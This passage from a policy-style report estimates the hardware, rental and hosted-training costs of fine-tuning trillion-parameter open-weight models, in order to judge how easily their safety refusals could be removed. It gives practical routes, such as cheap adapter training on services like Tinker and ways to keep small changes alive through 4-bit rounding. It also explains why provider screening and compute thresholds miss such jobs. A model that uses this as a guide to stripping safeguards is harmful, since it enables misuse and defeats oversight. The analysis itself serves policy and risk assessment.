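Some desktop computers have a large memory that the main processor and the graphics processor share, so data doesn't have to move between the two. Apple has sold the Mac Studio with up to 512 GB of shared memory, and Nvidia's DGX Spark has 128 GB. DeepSeek-V3 takes at least 336 GB in 4-bit form, so it fits on the 512 GB Mac Studio but not on one DGX Spark or two combined.

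Mac owners have run DeepSeek-V3 this way. Training it there with QLoRA looks possible on paper, since 512 GB would leave more than 100 GB for activations and adapters, but the well-documented results are for running the model. NVIDIA's guide to fine-tuning on the Spark with LLaMA-Factory covers adapter, QLoRA and full training, with LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen as examples. The Spark's 128 GB limits it to much smaller models than those discussed here. Unsloth (2026), which makes a competing fine-tuning program, reports that 16-bit adapter training takes 63 GB for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. KTransformers can't easily be used for training on either desktop, because its ready-made packages are for x86 processors and both machines use Arm chips.

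### Training from solid-state drives

A solid-state drive (SSD) costs far less per gigabyte than host memory but is much slower. Fuyou, a research system from Zhejiang University published in 2024, uses SSDs for full-parameter training. It keeps the optimizer states on the drives. As soon as the GPU finishes computing one layer's gradients, the CPU reads that layer's states, updates them and writes them back while the GPU continues with the next layer. Its developers trained a 175-billion-parameter model, the size of GPT-3, on one RTX 4090. They reported speed and capacity, but no finished model that could be compared with others. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (2026) continues the work on single-GPU training.

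Full training of DeepSeek-V3 by this method would wear out the drives. Each update writes 9.4 TB, or 14 bytes per parameter, because it rewrites the 32-bit weights, both running averages and the 16-bit weights. A good 2 TB consumer drive is typically rated for about 1,200 TB of writing over its life. Six of them could hold the 10.7 TB that training has to store, and would reach their rated limit after about 770 updates. Training on five million tokens, at 8,192 tokens per update, would take about 610 updates, or about 80% of that limit.

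Adapter training only reads the frozen weights, so it causes almost no wear on the drive. Each update would require reading 1,342 GB twice, once for each pass, provided the program took all 16 sequences through one layer before loading the next. From a single drive at 7 GB per second, that takes about 380 seconds, not quite twice as long as the KTransformers step. The 10,000 examples would take about 67 hours, and the machine would not need a terabyte of host memory. This is only a calculation, and someone would have to write the software. Still, it suggests that high memory prices are a weaker protection than they seem, even though SSDs have become more expensive too. NAND Research (2026) notes that some 1 TB consumer drives had doubled in price to nearly 90 dollars.

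Running a model from an SSD is much more common than training one that way, but it uses the drive far less efficiently. To generate one token, DeepSeek-V3 uses about 20 billion parameters from its routed experts, or 10 GB in 4-bit form, and the next token may need different ones. In training, each expert that the program reads serves every token in the batch that needs it. Unsloth estimates that the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, compressed to 1.8 bits per parameter, generates about 10 tokens per second with one 24 GB card and 256 GB of host memory. With less memory, it can still run from an SSD, but more slowly. These figures are not evidence that the same computer could train the model.

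### Pooling cards over the internet

Petals, which Borzunov and colleagues introduced in 2022, spreads a model across volunteers' computers. Each volunteer's graphics card holds a few consecutive layers, and a user sends intermediate results through the chain. Early demonstrations ran BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, at about one token per second. Later versions added support for Llama 3.1 405B, but the project's list of models does not include DeepSeek-V3.

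The system was designed for adapter training as well as for running models. During training, the volunteers' machines keep their layers frozen and pass gradients back along the chain, while the user's computer stores and updates the adapters. However, most of the published measurements are for text generation and forward passes, and the public network hosted its largest models mainly so that people could run them.

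DeepSeek-V3 in 4-bit form would need at least fourteen 24 GB cards, or about eighteen to leave working memory. For an update on 8,192 tokens, each volunteer would pass on 117 MB, which takes over 9 seconds on a home connection with an upload speed of 100 megabits per second. Eighteen transfers in each direction would take between five and six minutes if none overlapped. That is slower than KTransformers, but not hopelessly slow, and no participant would have to buy a server. It would be harder to find eighteen people willing to leave their machines on for days. Anyone who wanted to remove a model's safeguards would also need volunteers who agreed to this or didn't ask about the purpose of the training.

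## Trillion-parameter models and newer servers

The largest open-weight models of late 2026 have about four times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3. Growth on that scale could restore the hardware barrier to modifying the strongest open models, unless server capacity also grows.

### How large the models have become

The Beijing company Moonshot AI reached a trillion parameters in July 2025 with its Kimi K2 base model (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K2*, 2025). A year later it released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. Each token uses 104 billion of these, and the router picks 16 of 896 experts, according to the model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company released an improved version in November, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists the same total size.

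Other Chinese developers have also released trillion-parameter models. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 1.0 trillion total and 42 billion active.

The French company Mistral opened a preview of its Large 4 model on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 1.05 trillion total and 52 billion active parameters, though early coverage put the active count at 49 to 52 billion. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, which it wants customers to run on their own hardware and customise with their own data (Amazon, 2026). Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* lists 1.1 trillion total and 55 billion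 active parameters for Ergo.

All of these are mixture-of-experts models, so the computation they need has grown much less than the memory. Adapter training on 5 million tokens would take about 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations for Kimi K3, a quarter of what Llama 3.1 405B needs. One H100 running at the speed Meta reached could do that in under an hour and a half if the model fit in its memory.

### What fits on one node

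Nvidia's newer data-centre GPUs have much more memory. The cloud company Spheron lists 80 GB for the H100, 141 GB for the H200 and 192 GB for the B200. The B300 has 288 GB. The total memory of an eight-GPU node has therefore grown from 640 GB with H100s to 2,304 GB with B300s, although somewhat less is usable.

Real 4-bit model files are larger than estimates based on half a byte per parameter. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* reports 626 GB for Ergo in MXFP4, 1.17 TB in MXFP8 and 2.22 TB in BF16. MXFP4 and MXFP8 store each number in 4 or 8 bits and add a shared scaling factor for every 32 numbers. Ergo's 4-bit file takes 0.56 bytes per parameter, 13 per cent more than the estimate.

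The table shows the most precise format in which each model's frozen weights would fit on one node for adapter training. The calculation reserves 15 GB per GPU for adapters, activations and buffers, about what Snowflake needed for short texts with Llama 3.1 405B. For models without a published file size, it estimates the size from Ergo's ratios. The last column applies the usual 16 bytes per parameter.

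| Model | Total parameters | H100 node (640 GB) | H200 node (1,128 GB) | B200 node (1,536 GB) | B300 node (2,304 GB) | B300 nodes for full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.0 trillion | none | 4-bit | 8-bit | BF16 | 7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | none | 4-bit | 8-bit | BF16 | 8 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | none | 4-bit | 8-bit | 8-bit | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | none | 4-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | 12 |
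| Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | none | none | none | 4-bit | 20 |

Mint reports that running Ergo requires at least four GB300 GPUs for the 4-bit version, eight Blackwell-generation GPUs (which include the B200 and B300) for the 8-bit version, and sixteen GPUs for the BF16 version.

Kimi K3 is slightly too large for the B200 node. Its published dimensions imply that the routed experts hold about 2.72 trillion parameters, which take up roughly 1.45 TB in MXFP4. That would leave 90 GB on the whole node for everything else, including more than 50 billion other parameters. Dell's copy of Moonshot AI's model card lists a B300 server as the compatible machine.

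Owners of older servers can still combine them. Kimi K3's 4-bit weights take up about 1.6 TB and could fit on the three H100 nodes in HPC-AI's recipe for DeepSeek-V3, with only 14 GB to spare on each GPU. HPC-AI's software would also need to support the new architecture and the 4-bit format.

### Mistral Large 4 as an example

Mistral put effort into the safeguards of Mistral Large 4. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the company reports that the model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate it measured among open models. It also concedes that the model could make real attacks easier. The licence allows further training, and any refusals that Mistral trained into the weights are vulnerable to the same removal methods as those of smaller models.

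In BF16, the weights take up 2.1 TB. They would need four H100 nodes or two H200 nodes, but a single B300 node could hold them with about 25 GB left per GPU. Training an adapter on the BF16 weights would avoid the problems of compressing them to 4 bits.

At half a byte per parameter, the 4-bit version would take 525 GB, but Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* gives the actual file size as about 610 GB and says Mistral asks for four B200s or B300s to run it. Loading the file on an H100 node leaves less than 4 GB free per GPU, too little for training without offloading. Four B200s would each have nearly 40 GB free, so half a node looks sufficient for adapter training on short texts.

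Full-parameter training takes 16.8 TB of memory, which requires 27 H100 nodes but only eight B300 nodes. Those eight nodes have 64 GPUs, fewer than the 88 H100s needed for the much smaller Llama 3.1 405B. Offloading the optimizer states and 32-bit weights to host memory would leave about 4.2 TB on the GPUs and put 12.6 TB on the hosts. Four B300 nodes could then be enough if each had more than 3 TB of host memory, though the run would be slower.

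A company could assemble eight such nodes without much trouble. The small group with 10,000 dollars would have difficulty renting them for long enough to get the software working, as Nous's trials with Llama 3.1 405B suggest.

### Models released in 4-bit form

Most open-weight models used to be released in 16-bit or 8-bit form, and users compressed them if they had to. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work in 4 bits, using quantization-aware training from the first fine-tuning stage onwards. In this method, the program rounds the weights to 4-bit values whenever it calculates with them but applies the updates to a more precise copy, so the model learns to perform well despite the rounding.

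Storing the weights in 4 bits makes the model smaller to download and run, but training software often expects BF16. Users can expand the weights to 16 bits, as they did with DeepSeek-V3's FP8 weights. IT之家's report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* puts the BF16 size of K3.1 Pro at about 5.6 TB. Holding the weights alone would take three B300 nodes or nine H100 nodes, so someone whose software requires BF16 needs three times as many B300 nodes as someone whose software can leave the weights compressed.

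QLoRA avoids this by expanding only one matrix at a time. Moore Threads, a Chinese chip company, already does something similar to run K3.1 Pro. According to IT之家's *Day-0 支持*, the company's software converts the 4-bit experts to FP8 during the calculation and reuses the same working memory from layer to layer, so it never needs a full FP8 copy. Training would have to repeat the conversion in the backward pass, which would take extra time but little memory. Someone would still have to write and test that code for each new architecture.

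Rounding after a merge is already a problem with FP8, and it becomes more serious if the modifier wants to distribute a single 4-bit file. NVIDIA explains that a 4-bit floating-point number can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, along with their negatives, each multiplied by a scaling factor shared by a block of weights. If the adapter changes a weight's stored value from 2 to 2.2, compressing the result rounds it back to 2.

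Rounding modified weights back to 4 bits erases small changes more readily in models released in 4-bit form than in others. In a BF16 model, the original weights lie anywhere between the values the 4-bit format permits, so even a small change pushes some of them across a rounding boundary. In a 4-bit release, every compressed weight is already at a permitted value, so any change smaller than half the distance to the next value disappears, as long as the scaling factors stay the same. A slight change in behaviour, such as a weaker tendency to refuse, could easily consist of many changes that small.

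The simplest way around this is to distribute the adapter as a separate 16-bit file, which users load alongside the unchanged 4-bit model. Another is to adapt only matrices that the developer left at higher precision, which may include the attention layers. Someone with more resources could repeat the quantization-aware training so that the new behaviour survives the rounding. Amazon removed this difficulty for Ergo by publishing the model in BF16 as well as in both compressed formats.

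Careful compression preserves more of a model's quality. NVIDIA compressed its 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra from 1,121 GB to 352.3 GB and reports that it matched the BF16 version on nearly every benchmark, though this took several attempts. The engineers put the routed experts in 4 bits but kept the shared experts in 8 bits and the attention matrices in 16, so the file shrank to about a third of its original size rather than a quarter. One risk was that a single unusually large weight could stretch the scale for its block so far that many of the block's other weights became zero.

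Mistral AI found more visible losses in the 4-bit version of its previous large model, which has 675 billion parameters. *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4* reports that this version gets worse on texts longer than about 64,000 tokens and slightly worse on images, probably because the engineers had calibrated it mainly on text. For fine-tuning, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* recommends the FP8 version, since it can be more precise in some situations. Following that advice requires a newer server. According to NVIDIA's *mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, the FP8 version runs on one H200 or B200 node, while the 4-bit version also runs on a node of H100s or the older A100s.

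These developers measured ordinary ability, so their results don't show how well a newly trained change survives compression. Anyone modifying a model would have to test that separately.

### Training at this size

People other than the developers can already train adapters for trillion-parameter models with published software such as KTransformers. Mint reports that Amazon's cloud service SageMaker supports fine-tuning of Ergo.

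Along with K3's weights, Moonshot also published a technical report and three pieces of the training infrastructure it used itself, MoonEP, FlashKDA and AgentEnv, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Outsiders will need this help because K3 has a new design. It uses one kind of attention in 69 layers and another in the remaining 24, and its experts process a compressed version of each token. IT之家 reports that Moonshot replaced some of the attention layers again in K3.1 Pro, so code written for K3 in July would have needed changes in November.

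K3's experts are also more awkward to adapt. It has about 82,000 across its layers, compared with fewer than 15,000 in DeepSeek-V3. Rank-8 adapters on all of them would contain about 13 billion trained values and need about 210 GB during training, four times as much as for DeepSeek-V3. With a fine-tuning set of 5 million tokens, the average expert would process about 89,000 tokens, little more than half as many as in DeepSeek-V3. This strengthens the case for training only the attention layers and shared experts.

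Growth in model size is a serious obstacle for someone with a workstation. If host memory rises in proportion to total parameters, the April 2026 version of KTransformers would need about 1 TB for Mistral Large 4 and 2.6 TB for Kimi K3. At $20 per gigabyte, the memory alone would cost about $20,000 for Mistral Large 4 and $52,000 for K3. Programs that keep K3's experts in 4 bits and avoid storing a second copy could bring its memory closer to 1.5 TB, or $30,000. Speed is less of an obstacle. If it is inversely proportional to active parameters, the 40 tokens per second measured on DeepSeek-V3 in 2025 would become about 14 for K3, and one pass through 10,000 short examples would take about four days.

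Two cases give an idea of what broader training can achieve at this size, though in both the developer did the training. Mistral spent three weeks on reinforcement learning between the preview of Large 4 and the release of its weights. Lautier reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, rose from 28 to 41 per cent. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by applying large-scale reinforcement learning to K3 in hundreds of subject areas. According to IT之家, the score rose from 0.9 to 5.1 per cent on Agent Arena, which uses real user sessions to estimate how much a model improves on the average one. Neither account gives the hardware used for the reinforcement learning. Mistral had 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips for training Large 4 from scratch, far more than the 64 GPUs that could hold it for full training.

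### Growth of models and of servers

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has almost seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. Node memory grew much less over those two years, but so did the weights' size in bytes, because K3 comes in a 4-bit format and Llama 3.1 405B originally came in BF16.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Kimi K3 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 2.8 trillion | 6.9 times |
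| Weights in original format | 810 GB | about 1,600 GB | 2 times |
| Memory of one node | 640 GB (H100) | 2,304 GB (B300) | 3.6 times |
| Nodes to hold the weights | 2 | 1 | half |
| Nodes for full training | 11 | 20 | 1.8 times |

Adapter training on the largest open model has therefore become easier for anyone who can use the newest server, while full training has become harder. Full training doesn't benefit from the 4-bit format because the optimizer still needs high-precision copies of the weights and its running averages. The comparison doesn't account for price, and a B300 node costs considerably more than an H100 node.

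Developers can't repeat the move from 16 bits to 4. A 6-trillion-parameter model in today's 4-bit formats would take up about 3.4 TB, more than any node in the table can hold. Lautier mentions Unsloth's versions of Mistral Large 4, which take 302 to 378 GB at 2 bits and 233 GB at 1 bit. The 2-bit versions would fit in a Mac Studio with 512 GB, but nobody has published measurements of how much the compression degrades performance. If it degrades performance a lot, node memory will have to grow as fast as the models do.

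### Choosing a smaller model

Someone who wants a capable model without safeguards doesn't have to pick the largest. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware compared open-weight models using the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Kimi K3 scored 44. GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 42 with 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3. Mistral Large 4's preview scored 38, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 36.

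The weights of a 320-billion-parameter model take about 180 GB in 4-bit form, so three H100s could train an adapter for it. In FP8, the model fits on one H100 node with about 300 GB to spare. This older equipment can't train the trillion-parameter models by itself, but it is ample for a model of this size.

Size still helps with some kinds of work. In Moonshot's own comparison, which IT之家 reproduces, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while an October update of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Tom's Hardware lists at 552 billion parameters, scored 42.3. But the update was slightly ahead on DeepSWE, a programming test, with 77.0 against 75.5.

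Larger models have a similarly small advantage in cyber ability, where misuse is an obvious concern. GLM-5.3-Flash and the preview of Mistral Large 4 both scored 50 on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index. The Mistral model, which is larger, scored higher on one of the index's three tests (82 per cent against 74) and lower on the other two. Attackers who used GLM-5.3-Flash would lose little of the ability these tests measure and would need less than a third of the memory.

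## Renting the hardware or the whole training service

Someone who needs a very large server for only a few days has little reason to buy one, because cloud companies rent out GPUs by the hour. The customer avoids the purchase price but still has to split the model across GPUs, convert its weights and recover from crashes. Some cloud companies also offer hosted training, in which the customer sends examples and the company trains the model. The company handles most of that work, but the customer depends on a company that can see the job and refuse it.

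### What a day of GPUs costs

Rental prices for the same chip differ more than fourfold. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists H100s from $1.49 an hour on the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.98 on Microsoft's Azure. Nebius and GMI Cloud, which specialise in renting out GPUs, charge rates in between. Nebius raised its on-demand prices by 17 to 21 per cent on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

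The last two columns of the table give the one-day rental price of hardware known to be sufficient. Snowflake trained adapters for Llama 3.1 405B on eight H100s, and the Colossal-AI recipe for DeepSeek-V3 uses 24.

| Provider | H100, per hour | H200, per hour | B200, per hour | 8 H100s for a day | 24 H100s for a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI Cloud, mid-2026 | $2.00 | $2.60 | $4.00 | $384 | $1,152 |
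| Nebius, from October 2026 | $4.50 | $5.40 | $8.50 | $864 | $2,592 |
| Amazon, reserved and prepaid | $5.97 | | | $1,146 | $3,439 |
| Microsoft Azure | $6.98 | | | $1,340 | $4,020 |

Snowflake's run of 20 million tokens took about a day, so it would cost about $1,340 even at Azure's rate. Colossal-AI's developers gave no running time, so a full job on 24 GPUs could cost either more or less than one day's rental.

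Newer chips can make a job cheaper even though they cost more per hour. At Nebius, two H200 nodes cost $2,074 a day and hold DeepSeek-V3 in BF16 with over 900 GB of memory to spare. Three H100 nodes cost $2,592 a day and leave less memory free. One B300 node costs $1,824 a day and can hold the 4-bit weights of Kimi K3.

The small group's $10,000 would buy 5,000 GPU-hours at $2 each, but it buys only 2,222 at Nebius's new rate, enough to run three H100 nodes for just under four days. Using the 2,086 GPU-hours that Nous reported for Hermes 3 would leave almost nothing for failed attempts.

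Rental prices rose during 2026, which is unusual for ageing chips. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites an index by Silicon Data in which the H100 rose from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 in August, and the B200 from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. Another index, by Ornn Data, shows a much steeper increase for the B200. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that, between January and October, this index rose 35 per cent for the H100, 120 per cent for the B200 and 160 per cent for the H200.

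A second iXBT article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 54, 111 and 143 per cent from the same data, with 9 per cent for the old A100. These figures may belong to a different comparison, because Asianet Newsable reports that rents exceeded what steady depreciation would predict by 9 to 143 per cent. The iXBT article adds that H100 and B200 rents fell by about 23 per cent early in the year, so the increase since the spring is larger than the increase since January.

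Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the posted prices of 75 providers. The median for the newest chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. For a group that includes the H100 and H200, it rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, but that group also contains much cheaper cards. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, though the indexes all show prices rising for recent data-centre chips.

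Buying has become even more expensive. In September 2026, Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000* reported an offer of new 64 GB server memory modules in Shenzhen at $3,170 each, more than twice the estimate for the second quarter. Twenty-four of them, enough for the original KTransformers machine, would cost about $76,000. That would rent an eight-H100 node from Nebius for 88 days. The offer was for one batch in one warehouse, and other buyers may pay less, but renting is cheaper for anyone who doesn't already own the memory.

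### Finding servers that are linked together

A job that fits on one server can run on any available machine, but one that needs three servers requires them at the same time, in the same place and with a fast network between them. GMI Cloud warns that the cheapest listings may not include guaranteed availability or full bandwidth. The company has an interest in saying so because it doesn't offer the lowest prices, but the warning is consistent with what full sharding requires. On a poor connection, the GPUs spend much of their time waiting for weights, and the customer pays for that time.

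Large clusters have been hard to find. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI companies find GPUs, compared searching for a cluster in April 2026 to buying drugs. In China in September, Shanghai Metals Market recorded a customer who offered 100,000 yuan a month per H100 server for three months, 18 per cent above the top of the usual range, and found no supplier. Another customer wanted 16 H100 servers but would accept ten H200 servers instead.

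Those customers wanted servers for months, so their difficulties are only indirect evidence about someone who needs three servers for a weekend. Amazon offers short reservations, called Capacity Blocks, at $47.76 an hour for each server with eight H100s. Customers pay in advance, according to IntuitionLabs, so if the software fails on the first day, they have still paid for the remaining hours.

### Amazon's recipe for DeepSeek-R1

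In May 2025 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, published instructions for fine-tuning the full DeepSeek-R1 on SageMaker. The AWS *Artificial Intelligence* blog lists the post as the second in a series, after one on R1's distilled versions, which are smaller models trained on R1's answers. According to a copy of the post at HKU SPACE AI Hub, customers can run the fine-tuning as a single training job or on HyperPod, Amazon's system for managing a longer-lived cluster.

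The customer needs two to four servers with eight GPUs each, and must first ask Amazon to raise the account's quota for them. At the Capacity Block rate, two servers would cost $2,292 a day and four would cost $4,585. Many people could afford that but can't be sure of getting the servers on the day they want them.

R1 in BF16 is slightly too large for the GPU memory of two H100 servers, so a run on two must compress the frozen weights or keep some of them in host memory. The version of AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod recipes* that included the full R1 also supported QLoRA, which would make the weights fit. A customer using the recipe doesn't have to work out how to fit the model on the servers, but still has to convert the weights, set up storage and find out why a run has stopped.

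Ready-made recipes also go out of date. Version 2.0.0 of the collection, which AWS recommends for new projects, includes R1 only in distilled versions of up to 70 billion parameters, and the largest open-weight model it covers has 120 billion. The older recipes remain available separately, but they require older software. Amazon supports fine-tuning of its own trillion-parameter Ergo on SageMaker, so it probably shortened the list more because of which models it wants to maintain than because of any technical limit on size.

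### Tinker and training by the token

Thinking Machines, the company behind *LoRA Without Regret*, launched a hosted training service called Tinker in October 2025. The customer writes a training program and runs it on an ordinary computer. The program names a model and sends batches of text to Tinker, which performs the forward and backward passes on its own GPUs. *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that customers control the training algorithm and can write it as if they had a single device. Tinker allocates the GPUs, schedules the work and recovers when a GPU crashes.

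Tinker trains only adapters. The Decoder reports that this lets several training runs share the same hardware. The frozen weights are identical for every customer, so one loaded copy can in principle serve many adapters at once, and the customers split the cost of the memory it uses.

The service began with Llama and Qwen models. It added the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 when it became generally available in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). By mid-November 2026, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had released that month. The table shows what one pass over 5 million tokens costs for some of the largest models. Each price is for the model's shortest context length on Tinker.

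| Model | Total parameters | Longest text at this price | Training, per million tokens | 5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 256K tokens | $32.00 | $160 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32K tokens | $4.84 | $24 |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines' own) | 975 billion | 64K tokens | $5.61 | $28 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 256K tokens | $14.58 | $73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (due to retire in October) | 671 billion | 32K tokens | $3.72 | $19 |
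| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 256K tokens | $4.98 | $25 |

For K3.1 Pro, the $160 is less than a tenth of the price of renting a B300 node for a day, and the customer doesn't have to write any code for the model's unusual architecture. Training on a dataset the size of Perplexity's, at the 2,000 tokens per example assumed earlier, would cost about $300 on DeepSeek-V3.1 and $2,560 on K3.1 Pro. Tinker also allows much longer texts than a small rented cluster. Colossal-AI's sample command for 24 GPUs allowed 256 tokens per sequence, and Tinker allows about a thousand times as many for K3.1 Pro.

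Paying by the token also makes mistakes cheaper. A customer who rents three nodes pays for every hour spent on a faulty configuration, whereas on Tinker the same customer can try a hundred examples for a few dollars at most, look at the answers and start again.

Reinforcement learning costs more because Tinker bills separately for the answers the model writes. Generating text with K3.1 Pro costs $25 per million tokens. A run with 100,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $11,400 for generation and training, not counting the prompts. The same run on DeepSeek-V3.1 would cost about $1,600. Beam (2026), a cloud company's comparison of Tinker's rates, reports that generation prices rose by about 50 per cent and training prices by about 10 per cent in July 2026. Thinking Machines attributed the increases to the cost of computing.

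The customer still has to produce good examples and test the result, and can only make changes that an adapter can represent. Tinker does not support full-parameter training of the kind used for Hermes 4. The provider also chooses which models are available. Tinker does not offer Llama 3.1 405B, and by June 2026 Thinking Machines had retired all the models Tinker launched with.

Tinker can generate text from the models it trains, but its separate service for production use is in beta and covers only the Inkling family. Anyone who wanted to run an adapted K3.1 Pro outside Tinker would need a B300 node or another company willing to host it. If a provider lets customers download their adapters, it can't get the files back by closing their accounts.

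### What providers can check

People who train on their own machines need nobody's permission, but those who rent hardware or use a training service have to accept terms of use and pay, which usually leaves a record of who they are. A company that rents out bare servers knows the customer's account, payments and amount of computing, but the customer chooses the software and may never say which model they are running. A company that runs the training itself also knows the model and handles every training example, so it is much better placed to notice a harmful job.

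During Tinker's private beta, developers had to request access from Thinking Machines (InfoQ, 2025), which gave the company a chance to review each applicant. The service opened to a wider public two months later, and by July 2026 new users received $150 in free credit, according to Beam. Amazon also decides on customers' quota requests before they can use the servers, though the main purpose is presumably to ration scarce machines.

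Terms of use help mostly after a provider has found misuse, by giving it grounds to close the account. Screening the training data could stop a job before it starts, but the provider has to judge what a dataset is for. Hospitals, security companies and political researchers all have good reasons to remove some of a model's refusals. Perplexity and Microsoft removed political refusals from R1 for purposes that few Western providers would object to. A strict screen would turn away some customers like these, but loosening it to accept them would let some harmful jobs through. Without published figures on rejected jobs, nobody outside the companies can estimate how well screening works.

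Nvidia has begun to check who will use the chips it sells. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPU rental companies must name their customers and state how much capacity each needs. Nvidia declined to comment. The company has also indicated that it won't sell to firms that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. These checks concern export controls and large customers, and Nvidia learns little from them about someone who rents one server for a day.

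### Why compute thresholds miss these jobs

Regulators often use the amount of computation to decide which AI projects deserve attention. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, so the threshold for that model is about 1.3 × 10²⁵.

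| Work on Llama 3.1 405B | Operations | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 100% |
| EU threshold for modifiers | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 33% |
| Hermes 4, all parameters, 56 billion tokens | 1.4 × 10²³ | 0.4% |
| Hermes 3, all parameters, 1.6 billion tokens | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 0.01% |
| Adapters, 20 million tokens | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.00008% |
| Adapters, 5 million tokens | 8.1 × 10¹⁸ | 0.00002% |

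The threshold, a third of the original training computation, is 1.5 million times what the smallest of these jobs used. Reaching it would take 8.8 million H100-hours at the speed Meta achieved and cost about $40 million at Nebius's rate. Even Hermes 4 used about one ninety-third of that computation.

The developer's own safety training would also fall below such a threshold, since DeepSeek's post-training of V3 took only 0.2 per cent as many GPU-hours as pre-training. Because training a model to refuse requires so little computation, there is no reason to expect that removing the refusals would require much.

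The EU rule has a different purpose. It is meant to spare the many businesses that adapt a model from the obligations of the company that built it, so a high threshold makes sense. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch the removal of safeguards would defeat that purpose. A single H100 performs 10¹⁸ operations in about 42 minutes, so a threshold at that level would cover an enormous number of harmless jobs, and it would not reveal what any job was for.

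### American rules on who may rent

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that handles export controls, proposed in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024), providers would also have to identify the person who ultimately owns each account, whether American or foreign, and make sure their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would have to report any transaction in which a foreign customer could train a large AI model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity.

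Almost three years later, the proposal is still not in force. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. KYC stands for "know your customer", the term banks use for identity checks. In 2026, *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, by VOVE ID, which sells such checks, still described the final rule as pending and expected providers to get a year to comply once BIS publishes it. The reporting duty for AI training also rested partly on a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

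The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS export-control authority over remote access to chips. BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service, not an export, so a foreign company could rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to ABP Live. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

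Without waiting for the bill, BIS issued an interim rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 H100s. A rental of 24 H100s is about 3 per cent of that limit and a rental of eight about 1 per cent, but BIS counts the combined use of all covered companies at a site.

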